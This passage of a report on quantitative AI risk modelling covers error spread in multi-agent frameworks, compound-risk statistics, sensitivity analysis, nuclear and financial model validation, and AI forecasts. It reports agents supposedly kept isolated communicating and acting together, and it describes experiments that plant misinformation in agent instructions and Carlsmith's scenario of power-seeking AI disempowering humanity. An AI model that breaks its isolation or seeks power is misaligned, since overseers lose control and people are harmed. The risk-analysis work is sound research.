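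The risk on their list closest to AI is "adverse consequences of technological advances", which they found to pose "very little risk". But they also note that most technological risks other than cyberattacks and data theft are unforeseen consequences that may only materialise in the future. Such risks have no history, so a model fitted to past events will give them a low rate whatever their true probability.

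The World Economic Forum has since given AI its own entry. *Global risks 2034* ranks "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 29th for severity over two years and 6th over ten. An analyst could add that entry to the model, but its rate would rest almost entirely on the survey. And because the ranking is for severity, it cannot replace an estimate of likelihood.

### Errors that spread among AI agents

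Small-scale experiments can provide better data. Developers increasingly build groups of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and exchange messages. A researcher can plant an error in such a group and count how many agents adopt it.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted an agent as having adopted this error if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if the output rejected it.

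In the LangChain and MetaGPT frameworks, the agents worked in a chain, and the error moved along it step by step. In LangGraph and CrewAI, a central agent passed work to the others, and the error spread quickly once the central agent adopted it. In AutoGen and CAMEL, the agents broadcast to the whole group, and the error spread almost everywhere within three steps. The error reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, including some with an agent assigned to review the others' work.

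In the two frameworks with a central agent, how far an error spread depended greatly on where it began. An error that began with the central agent reached 100% of the agents. When it began with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Securing the central agent would therefore prevent far more spread than securing any one worker.

Xie and colleagues described the spread with an equation for each agent:

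s(next round) = (1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − βs₁) × (1 − βs₂) × …]

Here s is the probability that the agent holds the error, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the same probability for the agents it reads. In one round, an agent holding the error passes it to a given reader with probability β, the strength of the link, and drops it with probability δ. The equation gives only average behaviour. An average of 50% of agents affected could mean half the agents in every run or all of them in half the runs, and an analyst would need a simulation to tell which.

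| Arrangement | Link strength β | Dropped per round δ |
|---|---|---|
| Central agent | 0.67 | 0 |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 |
| Chain with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 |

The low values of δ mean that the agents hardly ever corrected themselves after adopting the error. An error tends to grow at first if β × ρ is greater than δ, where ρ, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the pattern of links can amplify a signal. If four agents all read each other, ρ is 3. With the fitted values in the last row, β × ρ is then 1.11, about 44 times δ. This is so far above the tipping point that misestimating β by 10% would barely change the final result, because the error would still reach nearly every agent.

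This test can miss the danger in a strictly one-way chain. The chain's spectral radius is zero, so the test never predicts growth, yet a link strength of 0.92 can carry an error from the first agent to the last. Using one value of β for every link is also too simple when there is a central agent. If the central agent reads the workers' messages and accepts them as readily as the workers accept its messages, an error that starts with a worker should soon spread to the whole group. The experiment found much less spread, so the links from the workers to the central agent are probably weaker than the links from the central agent to the workers.

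The 100% figures may also overstate how far an ordinary mistake would spread, because the planted notice was part of the first agent's instructions, which language models learn to follow. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final product in fewer than 12% of cases for most combinations of framework and task. The strength of a link therefore depends on both the message and the agents.

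Xie and colleagues also conclude that errors become harder to correct over time. They report that an average of 1.0 rounds had contained the error before a correction at step 2, compared with 3.9 before one at step 6. But these averages only measure how long the error had been present. To find out whether late corrections work less well, they would have to compare how often early and late corrections succeed.

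Other work suggests that errors can also spread through links that a simple diagram of messages would leave out. In the design of *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), each agent in a chain receives the outputs of all the agents before it, so an early error can directly reach every later agent. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents can also store false claims in shared memory and reuse them. An error could return after every agent has dropped it, unless someone clears the memory.

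Analysts may omit some links because they believe those links cannot exist. In July 2026, OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation communicated and acted together, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR.

Leaving a link out of a model can make the estimated risk much too low, even if the link is unlikely to exist. Suppose a model treats 100 agents as isolated, each with a 1% probability of failing. The probability that more than half fail together is then practically zero. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agents share a hidden channel through which one failure brings down the rest, the probability of a mass failure rises to about 1 in 1,600.

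## Measuring compound effects and testing interventions

A compound effect is the difference between the combined effect of several risks and the effect expected if the risks were independent or if their separate effects were simply added. Its size depends on which baseline the analyst uses and on whether the analyst measures probabilities or losses.

### Joint probabilities

For two events E and F, the simplest measure is

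ratio = P(E and F) / (P(E) × P(F))

In the example network, a flaw and a failed response occur together 7.8% of the time. If they were independent, they would occur together 5.7% of the time. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1.37, compared with 1 for independent events.

Climate researchers call this ratio the likelihood multiplication factor. In *Global hotspots for the occurrence of compound events*, Ridder, Pitman and colleagues (2020) studied 27 pairs of hazards worldwide, using daily data from 1980 to 2014. In North America, the places where heavy rain and hail most often coincide also have high ratios. Ridder and colleagues take this as a sign of a common cause, such as severe thunderstorms.

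The Fréchet bounds limit the ratio to at most one divided by the larger of the two probabilities. This maximum is 100 for two events with a probability of 1% each, but only 2 if each has a probability of 50%. In the example network it is 3.3. Ratios for rare events can therefore look large, so it helps to report the difference as well, which is 2.1 percentage points in the example.

### A published factor of 9.5

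A wiki page on interactions between AI risks gives a set of risks a 0.4% probability of occurring together if they are independent and 3.8% if they compound, which is 9.5 times as likely. But the page's own inputs multiply to 0.036% for independent risks, which would make the factor about 106.

The inputs also conflict. The page gives one event a probability of 30%, but its other figures imply 40% under the coherence rule. If the product includes the 30% figure, replacing it with 40% raises the product to 0.048% and lowers the factor to about 79.

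These corrections change the factor enormously because its denominator is so small. The difference between the compound and independent cases changes only from 3.4 to about 3.8 percentage points. But that difference is no more trustworthy than the factor, since the page describes no simulation that could have produced the 3.8%. The factor of 9.5 is not usable as an estimate.

### Joint losses

For losses, the analyst subtracts the separate losses from the joint one:

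interaction = loss from both − loss from E alone − loss from F alone

If one event alone costs $10 billion, another alone costs $20 billion, and the two together cost $60 billion, then $30 billion is due to their interaction. All three figures should exclude any loss that would have happened anyway, or the analyst will subtract it twice.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that expected losses add up whether or not the risks are independent. Dependence changes how often severe losses coincide, while interaction changes how large the losses are. To see both effects, suppose that a flaw in the example network costs $10 billion alone and a failed response costs $20 billion alone.

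| Expected loss ($ billion) | If C and D were independent | In the network |
|---|---|---|
| Both together cost 30 (no interaction) | 7.90 | 7.90 |
| Both together cost 60 | 9.61 | 10.24 |

Without interaction, dependence raises the probability of losing the full $30 billion from 5.7% to 7.8% but leaves the expected loss unchanged, so an analyst who reports only expected losses could miss the dependence. With interaction, dependence also raises the expected loss, because the expensive combination happens more often.

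The size of a compound effect also depends on the baseline. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a common security formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, and argues that AI may affect all three factors at once. If AI raised each factor by 20%, risk would rise by 73%, compared with 60% if the three increases were added. The extra 13 points count as a compound effect if the baseline is additive, but not if it is multiplicative. The report treats the formula as a heuristic because the factors are not independent. For example, attackers adapt, and new defences can move the weak points.

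Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. Suppose each of two vaccines makes a side effect 1.5 times as common. Together they would make it 2 times as common if the increases added and 2.25 times as common if the ratios multiplied. An observed figure of 2.1 is more than additive and less than multiplicative. *A three-part model for the self-controlled case series design* tested how well a statistical method could classify combined effects in this way in simulated data. When the true figure was 2.75, which is above both baselines, the method classified it correctly in 64.1% of simulations with a rare side effect and 85.6% with a more common one. Records of joint AI failures are far sparser than vaccination records, so they are unlikely to show which baseline fits.

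Another measure divides the combined effect by the sum of the separate effects. In an example from *General framework of nonlinear factor interactions using bayesian networks for risk analysis*, drunk driving raises the probability of an accident by 89.5 percentage points and snow raises it by 1.8, while the two together raise it by 99.7, which gives a factor of 1.092. This measure suits losses better than probabilities, because a probability can't rise by more than 100 points, which limits the factor in this example to about 1.095.

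### Compounding, cascading and offsetting risks

Two harms are merely simultaneous if they occur in the same year by coincidence and do no more damage than they would have done separately. They compound if they occur together more often than independent events would, or if they do extra damage together. In a cascade, one harm helps cause the other.

*A typology of compound weather and climate events* sorts combinations of hazards by how they arise, and its four types apply fairly well to AI. An existing condition can make a hazard worse, as when a company is short of security staff before a cyberattack. Several hazards can strike the same place at the same time. Hazards can also follow one another, as when a second attack hits a company still recovering from the first. Finally, connected places can be harmed at the same time, as when hospitals in many countries use the same faulty model.

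The ratio of joint to independent probability cannot distinguish a cascade from a common cause. In the example network, the emergency response fails in 41% of cases with a flaw and 27% of those without one, even though the network has no link from the flaw to the response. If developers eliminated every flaw, the response would still fail 30% of the time. Climate researchers struggle to distinguish cascades from common causes even with long records. According to *Interaction between dry and hot extremes at a global scale*, drought and heat share drivers and also affect each other, and model assumptions make the cascading part hard to isolate.

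Two hazards can also occur together without causing damage. Ridder and colleagues note that the impact depends on who and what is exposed, so they describe their results as a record of potential compound events.

Some risks offset each other. Touzet and colleagues mention that advances in AI may enable more sophisticated cyberattacks and improve defensive tools. Suppose AI capability is equally likely to be low or high. At low capability, attackers make 100 attempts and 10% succeed. At high capability, they make 200 attempts, but better defences reduce the success rate to 5%. Either way, 10 attacks succeed. A simulation that drew the number of attempts and the success rate independently would produce between 5 and 20 successful attacks, with an average of 11.25, so it would exaggerate both the risk and the uncertainty about it.

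### Comparing scenarios with shared random numbers

To estimate a policy's effect, the analyst simulates the network with and without the policy and compares the results. Climate scientists make a similar comparison to estimate how much human activity has changed the odds of an extreme event. The common approach, described in *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025), is to compare the event's probability in the observed climate with its probability in a counterfactual climate without human emissions and land-use changes.

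Sampling error can hide a small effect if the simulations with and without a policy use different random numbers. Suppose the policy lowers the probability of shortened testing under competition from 0.7 to 0.6. The probability of severe harm then falls from 7.8% to 6.9%, a drop of 0.875 percentage points before rounding. With 10,000 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.37 points, so some comparisons would show almost no benefit.

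The remedy is to give both versions the same random numbers, much as the two hand-worked runs of the example network shared every number but the first. Nearly every run then ends the same way with and without the policy and cancels out, so the estimate depends only on the about 88 runs in 10,000 in which the policy prevents harm. The standard error drops to 0.09 percentage points. Without shared random numbers, reaching that precision would take about 157,000 runs of each version.

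Each event must use the same random number in both versions of the simulation. If a policy fixes the outcome for testing and the program skips that draw, the number meant for testing goes to the flaw, and every later event also gets a number meant for another event. The two versions then no longer match run for run.

Sharing values between the runs with and without a policy also matters for uncertain parameters. Suppose again that the probability of shortened testing under competition could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, and that the policy lowers it by 0.1 whatever its value. The probability of severe harm is between 6.1% and 9.6% without the policy and between 5.2% and 8.7% with it. If the analyst subtracts the results within each pass through the outer loop, the reduction is 0.875 percentage points every time. Comparing only the two ranges would make the benefit seem uncertain, because they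 overlap so much.

A model can thus give only a rough estimate of a risk's size and still show clearly what would reduce it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, that two models may give widely different estimates of annual damage yet rank the available interventions in the same order. They regard this agreement as a good sign. It is a weaker sign when the models omit the same factor. Several models of the example network that all left out competition might rank better testing and a better emergency response in the same order, but none would identify the most effective change.

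### Observing an event and bringing it about

In the example network, the probability of severe harm is 18% if an inspector finds that developers have cut testing short, but it would be 12% if a regulator forced every developer to cut testing short.

Shortening testing makes a flaw more likely, whatever the reason for shortening it. Discovering that testing was shortened is also evidence of intense competition, which weakens the emergency response. A regulator's order is not evidence of intense competition, because it shortens testing whether or not competition is intense.

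The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(B) for bringing an event about. The two calculations use the same probabilities of harm but weight them differently:

P(H | B) = P(A | B) × P(H | A, B) + P(not A | B) × P(H | not A, B)

P(H | do(B)) = P(A) × P(H | A, B) + P(not A) × P(H | not A, B)

When testing is short, the probability of severe harm is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% under intense competition and 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% without it. Competition is intense in 87.5% of the cases with short testing, so the probability of severe harm when short testing is observed is 0.875 × 20% + 0.125 × 4% = 18%. If short testing is imposed instead, the probability of intense competition stays at 50%, and the probability of severe harm is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%.

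In a simulation, the analyst observes an event by keeping only the runs in which it happened. To bring it about, she deletes the links leading into it, sets its value, and simulates everything else as usual. The same procedure tests policies:

| Change to the example network | Probability of severe harm |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8% |
| Prevent shortened testing | 1.5% |
| Make the response as reliable under competition as without it | 1.9% |
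| Remove intense competition | 0.85% |
| Remove competition and prevent shortened testing | 0.5% |

Removing competition reduces risk the most because it acts on both routes to harm. However, the benefits of separate policies cannot be added together. Preventing shortened testing alone lowers the 7.8% risk by 6.3 percentage points, and removing competition alone lowers it by 6.95. These reductions sum to 13.25 points, more than the entire risk, but the two policies together lower it by only 7.3 points because they prevent many of the same harms.

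All these results depend on the links being causal. Suppose that bad management leads developers to cut testing short and write flawed code, while testing itself has no effect on flaws. The five events could still occur together just as often as in the example network, but forcing developers to complete their tests would leave the probability of severe harm at 7.8%. No amount of data on these five events would let an analyst distinguish the two explanations. That would require an experiment, a record of management quality, or some other knowledge of how flaws arise.

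The calculation also assumes that a policy changes only its target. If developers paid for the compulsory tests by cutting their emergency teams, the response might fail 70% of the time under competition instead of 50%. Preventing shortened testing would then lower the probability of severe harm to 2%, not 1.5%. Because competition has no causes in the network, the probability of severe harm is 0.85% whether competition is observed to be absent or is removed. The two probabilities would differ if, for example, weak regulation encouraged competition and also left emergency services unprepared.

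In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the researchers behind the ransomware model compared two scenarios in their models of cyberattacks. These models take as inputs the scores of AI systems on benchmarks, which are standard tests of capability. In one scenario, attackers have unrestricted access to the most capable AI available at the time. In the other, their AI reaches the top of the benchmarks. The researchers entered the benchmark results as observed evidence, so the models can estimate how much damage to expect from attackers whose AI has a given score. They don't estimate the effect of changing the score, because a developer who trained a system to do worse on the benchmarks might leave attackers just as capable.

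### Finding the inputs that matter

Sensitivity analysis finds which inputs account for most of the change or spread in the output. The simplest version moves one input at a time from a low to a high value and holds the others at their central values. A tornado chart shows the results as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top. Here each of four probabilities in the example network moves by 0.2 in either direction:

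| Input | Central value | P(H) at low value | P(H) at high value | First-order Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw after shortened testing | 0.4 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 37% |
| Failed response under competition | 0.5 | 4.9% | 10.8% | 25% |
| Intense competition | 0.5 | 5.0% | 10.6% | 22% |
| Shortened testing under competition | 0.7 | 6.1% | 9.6% | 9% |

Such a chart is easy to read but doesn't show the effect of changing several inputs together. Adding the four separate increases to 7.8% suggests a worst case of 18.9%, but the probability of severe harm is 27% when all four inputs take their high values. The order of the bars also depends on each input's range, so an input can move to the top just because someone gave it a wider one.

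Sobol indices, in the table's last column, let all the inputs vary at once. The first-order index of an input X is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the output, Var is the variance and E[Y | X] is the average output when X has a given value. The index is the share of the output's variance that X explains by itself. The indices in the table assume that the inputs are independent and that every value in each range is equally likely. They add up to 93%, and interactions between inputs account for the other 7%. A total index for each input includes all the interactions in which it takes part:

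total S = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X]) / Var(Y)

Interactions become more important as the inputs become more uncertain. Suppose the output is the product of two independent inputs, each with mean 1 and variance v. Its variance is (1 + v)² − 1 = 2v + v². Each input alone contributes v, which leaves v² for the interaction:

interaction share = v² / (2v + v²) = v / (2 + v)

The interaction share is 5% when v is 0.1 and 33% when v is 1. Many inputs to AI risk models are less certain than that. If each input is lognormal, a common choice for quantities that vary by large factors, the interaction share is 24% when each input's 90% range spans a factor of ten and 75% when it spans a factor of one hundred. In the second case, studying one input at a time would explain only a quarter of the spread.

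Variance is a poor measure of some differences. Suppose one input decides whether a loss is certain to be $10 billion or is equally likely to be zero or $20 billion. The average is $10 billion in both cases, so the input's first-order Sobol index is zero, although anyone insuring against the loss would want to know its value. (Its total index, which counts interactions, is 50%.) Borgonovo's index compares whole distributions instead:

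δ = ½ × average over X of ∫ |f(y) − f(y | X)| dy

Here f(y) is the distribution of the output and f(y | X) is its distribution once X is known. The index is zero if knowing X would not change the distribution, and it can rise towards 1. In this example it is 0.5, calculated with a sum instead of the integral because there are only three possible losses. Borgonovo's indices do not add up to 100%, and estimating whole distributions can take many simulation runs.

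### When the inputs are dependent

Dependence between inputs makes first-order Sobol indices hard to interpret. If the output is the sum of two inputs with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, each input has an index of 90%. The indices add up to 180% because each one also counts the variance that the two inputs share. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters, although this is rarely justified. For instance, a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling the dependence between every pair of parameters is laborious, since five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

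Shapley values, from game theory, can divide a combined increase among its causes. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and triples their success rate. Successful attacks rise to six times the original number, an increase of 5 times that number. If the analyst adds the extra attackers first, they contribute 1 and the higher success rate contributes 4. In the opposite order, the success rate contributes 2 and the extra attackers contribute 3. Averaging over both orders gives 2 for the attackers and 3 for the success rate, which add up to the full increase of 5. The problem of dividing an increase arises in models of cyberattacks because AI can change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage.

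Shapley effects apply the same averaging to variance. When inputs are independent, each receives its own Sobol index plus an equal share of each interaction it is part of, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains. In the product of two inputs above, each gets 50% whatever the value of v. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) lists two main advantages of Shapley effects when inputs are dependent: they are never negative, and they always add up to one. In the correlated sum, each input again gets 50%.

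Calculating Shapley effects exactly takes a lot of computing time because it considers every subset of the inputs. The 23 uncertain inputs on the left side of the bow-tie model of losing control have more than eight million subsets. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, show that when a model is slow to run, a fast statistical approximation of it can give precise estimates in a reasonable amount of computing time.

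Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the ranking of inputs stays stable when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking shows where better evidence would help most, even if the model's total is doubtful, but it doesn't show which inputs a policy should change. For example, if the output depends on only one input, a second input that has a correlation of 0.8 with the first gets a Shapley effect of 32%, although the model never uses it. Measuring the second input would reduce uncertainty about the output, but a policy that changed it would not affect the output.

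## How far such simulations have been checked against events

If a model gives severe harm a 7.8% probability each year, one year's outcome cannot prove the model wrong. Testing the model requires a long record of comparable years, which advanced AI does not have. Nuclear power, the chemical industry and finance have used similar models for longer, and their records give some idea of how large the errors can be.

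### The nuclear record

Core damage frequency is the figure that analysts most often compare with experience. It measures how often a reactor's fuel is damaged severely enough to threaten public health if the radioactive material escaped. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, collected recent estimates for 61 American reactors. The estimates ranged from 4 to 100 events per million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) and averaged about 50 per million, or one every 20,000 reactor-years.

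The world's reactors have had accidents much more often than that, but how much more depends on which accidents are counted. The first three columns below come from the studies that Siu and colleagues reviewed. The last is the calculated probability of at least that many accidents if the American average applied everywhere and accidents were independent.

| Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Accidents per 10,000 reactor-years | Probability at the predicted rate |
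|---|---|---|---|
| 11, including early and experimental reactors | 14,400 | 8 | less than 1 in a billion |
| 6: Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three reactors at Fukushima | 15,400 | 4 | 1 in 6,600 |
| 4: Chernobyl, three reactors at Fukushima | 14,500 | 3 | 1 in 150 |
| 3: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | about 15,000 | 2 | 1 in 25 |

Much of the difference comes from Fukushima, where three reactors melted down. A count of damaged reactors should include all three, but a test that assumes independent accidents should count them once, because one tsunami struck them all. Even when they are counted once, the record fits the predicted rate poorly.

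Siu and colleagues, writing for the American regulator, object to pooling the world's reactors because it treats plants as interchangeable, although designs, sites and rules differ and plants have changed after past accidents. They consider the pooled figures too coarse for regulation, but accept that a large gap between those figures and the predictions should prompt analysts to re-examine their models. The American record alone is compatible with the predictions. The United States had one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one was 17% at the average predicted rate.

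The objection is reasonable, but it makes the estimates very hard to refute. If operators improve their plants after each accident, an analyst can always attribute the accident to an older, more dangerous fleet. Waiting for new evidence would take too long. At the predicted rate, a hundred reactors would average one such accident every 200 years, and showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher would take 60,000 reactor-years without an accident.

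The models' estimates for individual parts have matched events better than their totals have. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates analysts assumed for components generally agree with operating experience. The models' reliability estimates also agreed reasonably well with the record for four of the five types of safety system that researchers compared, and the fifth had too little data. Early expert guesses about how often accident sequences begin were too high. These checks support many of the inputs, but they don't test whether the models include every important way the parts can fail together.

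### What the models left out

In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama exposed a gap in reactor risk analysis. The *Reactor Safety Study* of the same year gave the fire only a cursory analysis, and engineers developed detailed fire models afterwards. A later French study found that core damage could be about as frequent during low-power operation and shutdown as at full power. Analysts had concentrated on full power, so they had missed a large part of the risk.

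More runs would not have revealed either omission. Suppose that theft of an AI system could also cause severe harm in the example network, with an independent probability of 2% a year. The true probability of severe harm would be 9.6%, but a million runs of the original network would still give 7.8%. More runs would also not reveal a missing link, such as the one between the supposedly isolated AI agents that turned out to be able to communicate.

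Published uncertainty ranges usually don't account for errors in the form of the model or for scenarios that nobody included. In the older nuclear studies, the upper end of the range was typically ten or more times the lower end, and Siu and colleagues note that even ranges this wide mostly reflect uncertainty about parameters.

### Separate teams, one plant

Giving several teams the same problem can also expose hidden assumptions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran four such exercises for nuclear plants, covering system reliability, common cause failures, human error and accident sequences. Poucet (1991) reviewed them in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*. In the second exercise, described in *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, ten teams analysed the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany.

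Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human error exercise, according to *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988). The organisers needed three rounds before the teams analysed the operators' tasks in similar enough detail for their answers to be compared.

In a later exercise, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant, and *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports their numbers in detail. The teams visited the site, received the same documents and could ask the same questions. Six teams estimated how often each of eleven listed failures would occur, although one of the six gave no figure for two of the failures. The seventh team counted barriers instead.

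The first estimates differed by a factor of up to about 25,000. Some of this difference came from misunderstandings. For one pipe, the teams assumed lengths between 10 and 900 metres, and one team counted only the few hours a year when it expected the pipe to be in use. The organisers then set the pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams calculated again.

| Failure | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, own assumptions | Highest ÷ lowest, common assumptions |
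|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Agreeing on the basic facts removed almost all of the disagreement about pipes but little of the disagreement about unloading arms. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the remaining spread was mostly a factor of ten to a hundred, and that the truck's unloading arm was the only exception. But their figures show three more exceptions, including the truck's tank, for which the spread grew.

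For the truck's arm, one team divided the accident into four possible causes. Failure records existed for only one of them, so the team guessed the figures for the other three. Those guesses made up most of the total, which was 350 times the next highest estimate. In other cases, teams chose different failure records, or different numbers from the same records.

The teams also disagreed about consequences. One team took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean the instant release of everything inside, while another took it to mean a partly broken roof. Their estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate if a ship's tank spilled it on water ranged from 8% to 60%. For accidents expected once in 100,000 years, their estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000.

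Lauridsen and colleagues found much better agreement about ranking. They report that all six teams with numerical estimates put rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely failures, but this holds only for the first round. In the second, one team raised its estimate for the truck's tank more than 600-fold, making it that team's fourth most likely failure.

The exercise could not show which team was right, because the accidents did not happen at the plant. But it showed that one team's result is a poor guide to the uncertainty. In an earlier European exercise, each team's own error range was much narrower than the spread between teams. The bow-tie estimate of losing control of AI comes from a single team, so its 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4% does not include any spread between teams.

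### Mortgage securities

Events have tested one use of Monte Carlo simulation in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks pooled mortgage-backed debts into collateralised debt obligations, securities that they sold in slices. The lowest slice took the first losses, so the top slice lost money only if many of the debts failed. Rating agencies used Monte Carlo simulation to judge the risk of each slice, and Standard & Poor's linked the separate defaults with a Gaussian copula.

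Standard & Poor's estimated that collateralized debt obligations with its top rating had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% defaulted, more than 200 times as many as predicted, according to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012).

The risk of this kind of security depends heavily on how correlated the defaults are. Suppose a large pool contains loans that each have a 5% probability of default, and the top slice loses money if more than 20% of them default. Under a Gaussian copula, the top slice loses money about once in 9,000 cases if the correlation is 0.05, and about once in 23 if it is 0.3. Records of individual defaults from years of rising house prices would do little to show which correlation was right.

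The comparison is close to a single observation of one crisis, despite the number of securities, because they all depended on the same housing market. Even so, 0.12% could be the correct long-run average only if a crisis this bad came at most once in about 1,170 years. The agencies also underestimated how many individual borrowers would default, so the copula caused only part of the error.

### The growth curve in AI 2027

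A model can include the right events but assume the wrong relationship between them. This was the main issue in a dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A supporting forecast used simulation to estimate when AI would be able to do the work of the best human programmers faster and more cheaply.

One version of the forecast extrapolated AI's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The simulation drew values for the current horizon, the horizon needed and the time each doubling takes. It also gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

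steady growth: nT

accelerating growth: T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The second expression never exceeds 10T, however many doublings AI still needs. The table shows the results when the first doubling takes five months and the goal is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The goal and the starting points are only illustrations.

| Starting horizon | Months to the goal, steady growth | Months to the goal, accelerating growth |
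|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47 | 31 |
| 15 seconds | 76 | 40 |
| 15 millionths of a second | 176 | 49 |

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous critic titotal, argued that the choice of curve affected AI 2027's forecast more than the inputs did. With the accelerating curve, making the starting point 60 million times worse delays the forecast by only a year and a half. Titotal also argued that this curve had little evidence behind it and fit past progress poorly. Drawing thousands of values for the other inputs made the forecast look more empirical than it was.

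Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, acknowledged several errors and revised the model, but defended accelerating growth. An AI system that could do any task a person can would have an unlimited horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. Longer tasks may also need fewer new skills each time, so going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may be easier than going from one-week tasks to two-week tasks. These arguments make some acceleration plausible, but they don't show when it begins or that each doubling should take 10% less time.

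In December 2025, the group replaced the model with one that represents the automation of AI research in more detail. The new model forecast fully automated coding about three years later than the old one did, a large shift that came mainly from rebuilding the model. The group attributed most of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then.

### Splitting an outcome into many steps

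Some estimates of AI risk multiply a chain of conditional probabilities. The best known is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that he first released in 2021. It considers the period up to 2070 and divides the catastrophe into six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
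| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive ones that seek power in unintended ways | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. A change of that size does not require a large change to any one step, because raising each of the first five probabilities by about a seventh, for example from 40% to 46%, roughly doubles the product.

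Listing enough things that must happen first can make almost any outcome look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this general problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this objection in a review of Carlsmith's report and put the risk above 77%.

Correct conditional probabilities multiply to the correct total, however many steps an outcome is split into. But errors in the same direction compound, and people may underestimate each step because they hesitate to call any step nearly certain. If an outcome has a true probability of 50% and six equally likely steps, each step should get 89%. Someone who says 84% for each step gets a total of 35%. With ten steps, the same five-point error gives 29%.

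People may also forget to condition each step on the earlier ones. In the example network, this mistake lowers the probability of severe harm from 7.8% to 5.7%. In Carlsmith's chain, if AI has already caused great damage by seeking power, it is probably unusually hard to control, and the probability of the fifth step should reflect that. Finally, a chain describes only one route, so the total probability must include any others.

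A good argument for breaking a forecast into steps is that people otherwise tend to overestimate the chance of outcomes that need many things to happen. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), most people preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on an event with a 50% chance. Multiplying the probabilities of the seven draws corrects this mistake, since the result is only 48%.

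Splitting can also raise an estimate if the list contains several ways for something to happen instead of several requirements. The team that divided the truck accident into four causes got by far the highest figure. Listing everything that must go right to avoid an AI catastrophe and multiplying those probabilities can likewise produce a high estimate of risk. Doing the calculation both ways is a useful check, because if the probabilities of catastrophe and safety don't add up to 100%, at least one list contains a mistake.

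### Whether the numbers help

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasters have no sound basis for such figures because there is no set of similar past events to count and no established theory from which to calculate the probability. In their view, forecasters are left with personal judgement, which looks more rigorous than it is when expressed as a number. In nuclear engineering, Siu and colleagues raise a milder concern, warning that the uncertainty in their results spans orders of magnitude, which readers should remember when they see several significant digits.

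Defenders reply that decisions about AI involve judgements of probability anyway, and that describing risks in words hides disagreement. In the ammonia exercise, for example, the teams did not agree on what "likely" or "catastrophic" meant. Carlsmith's six steps let reviewers show where they disagreed, which a statement only that the risk is serious would not. Jackson and colleagues want numerical thresholds for AI-enabled cyberattacks so that developers can tell when they are nearing a threshold.

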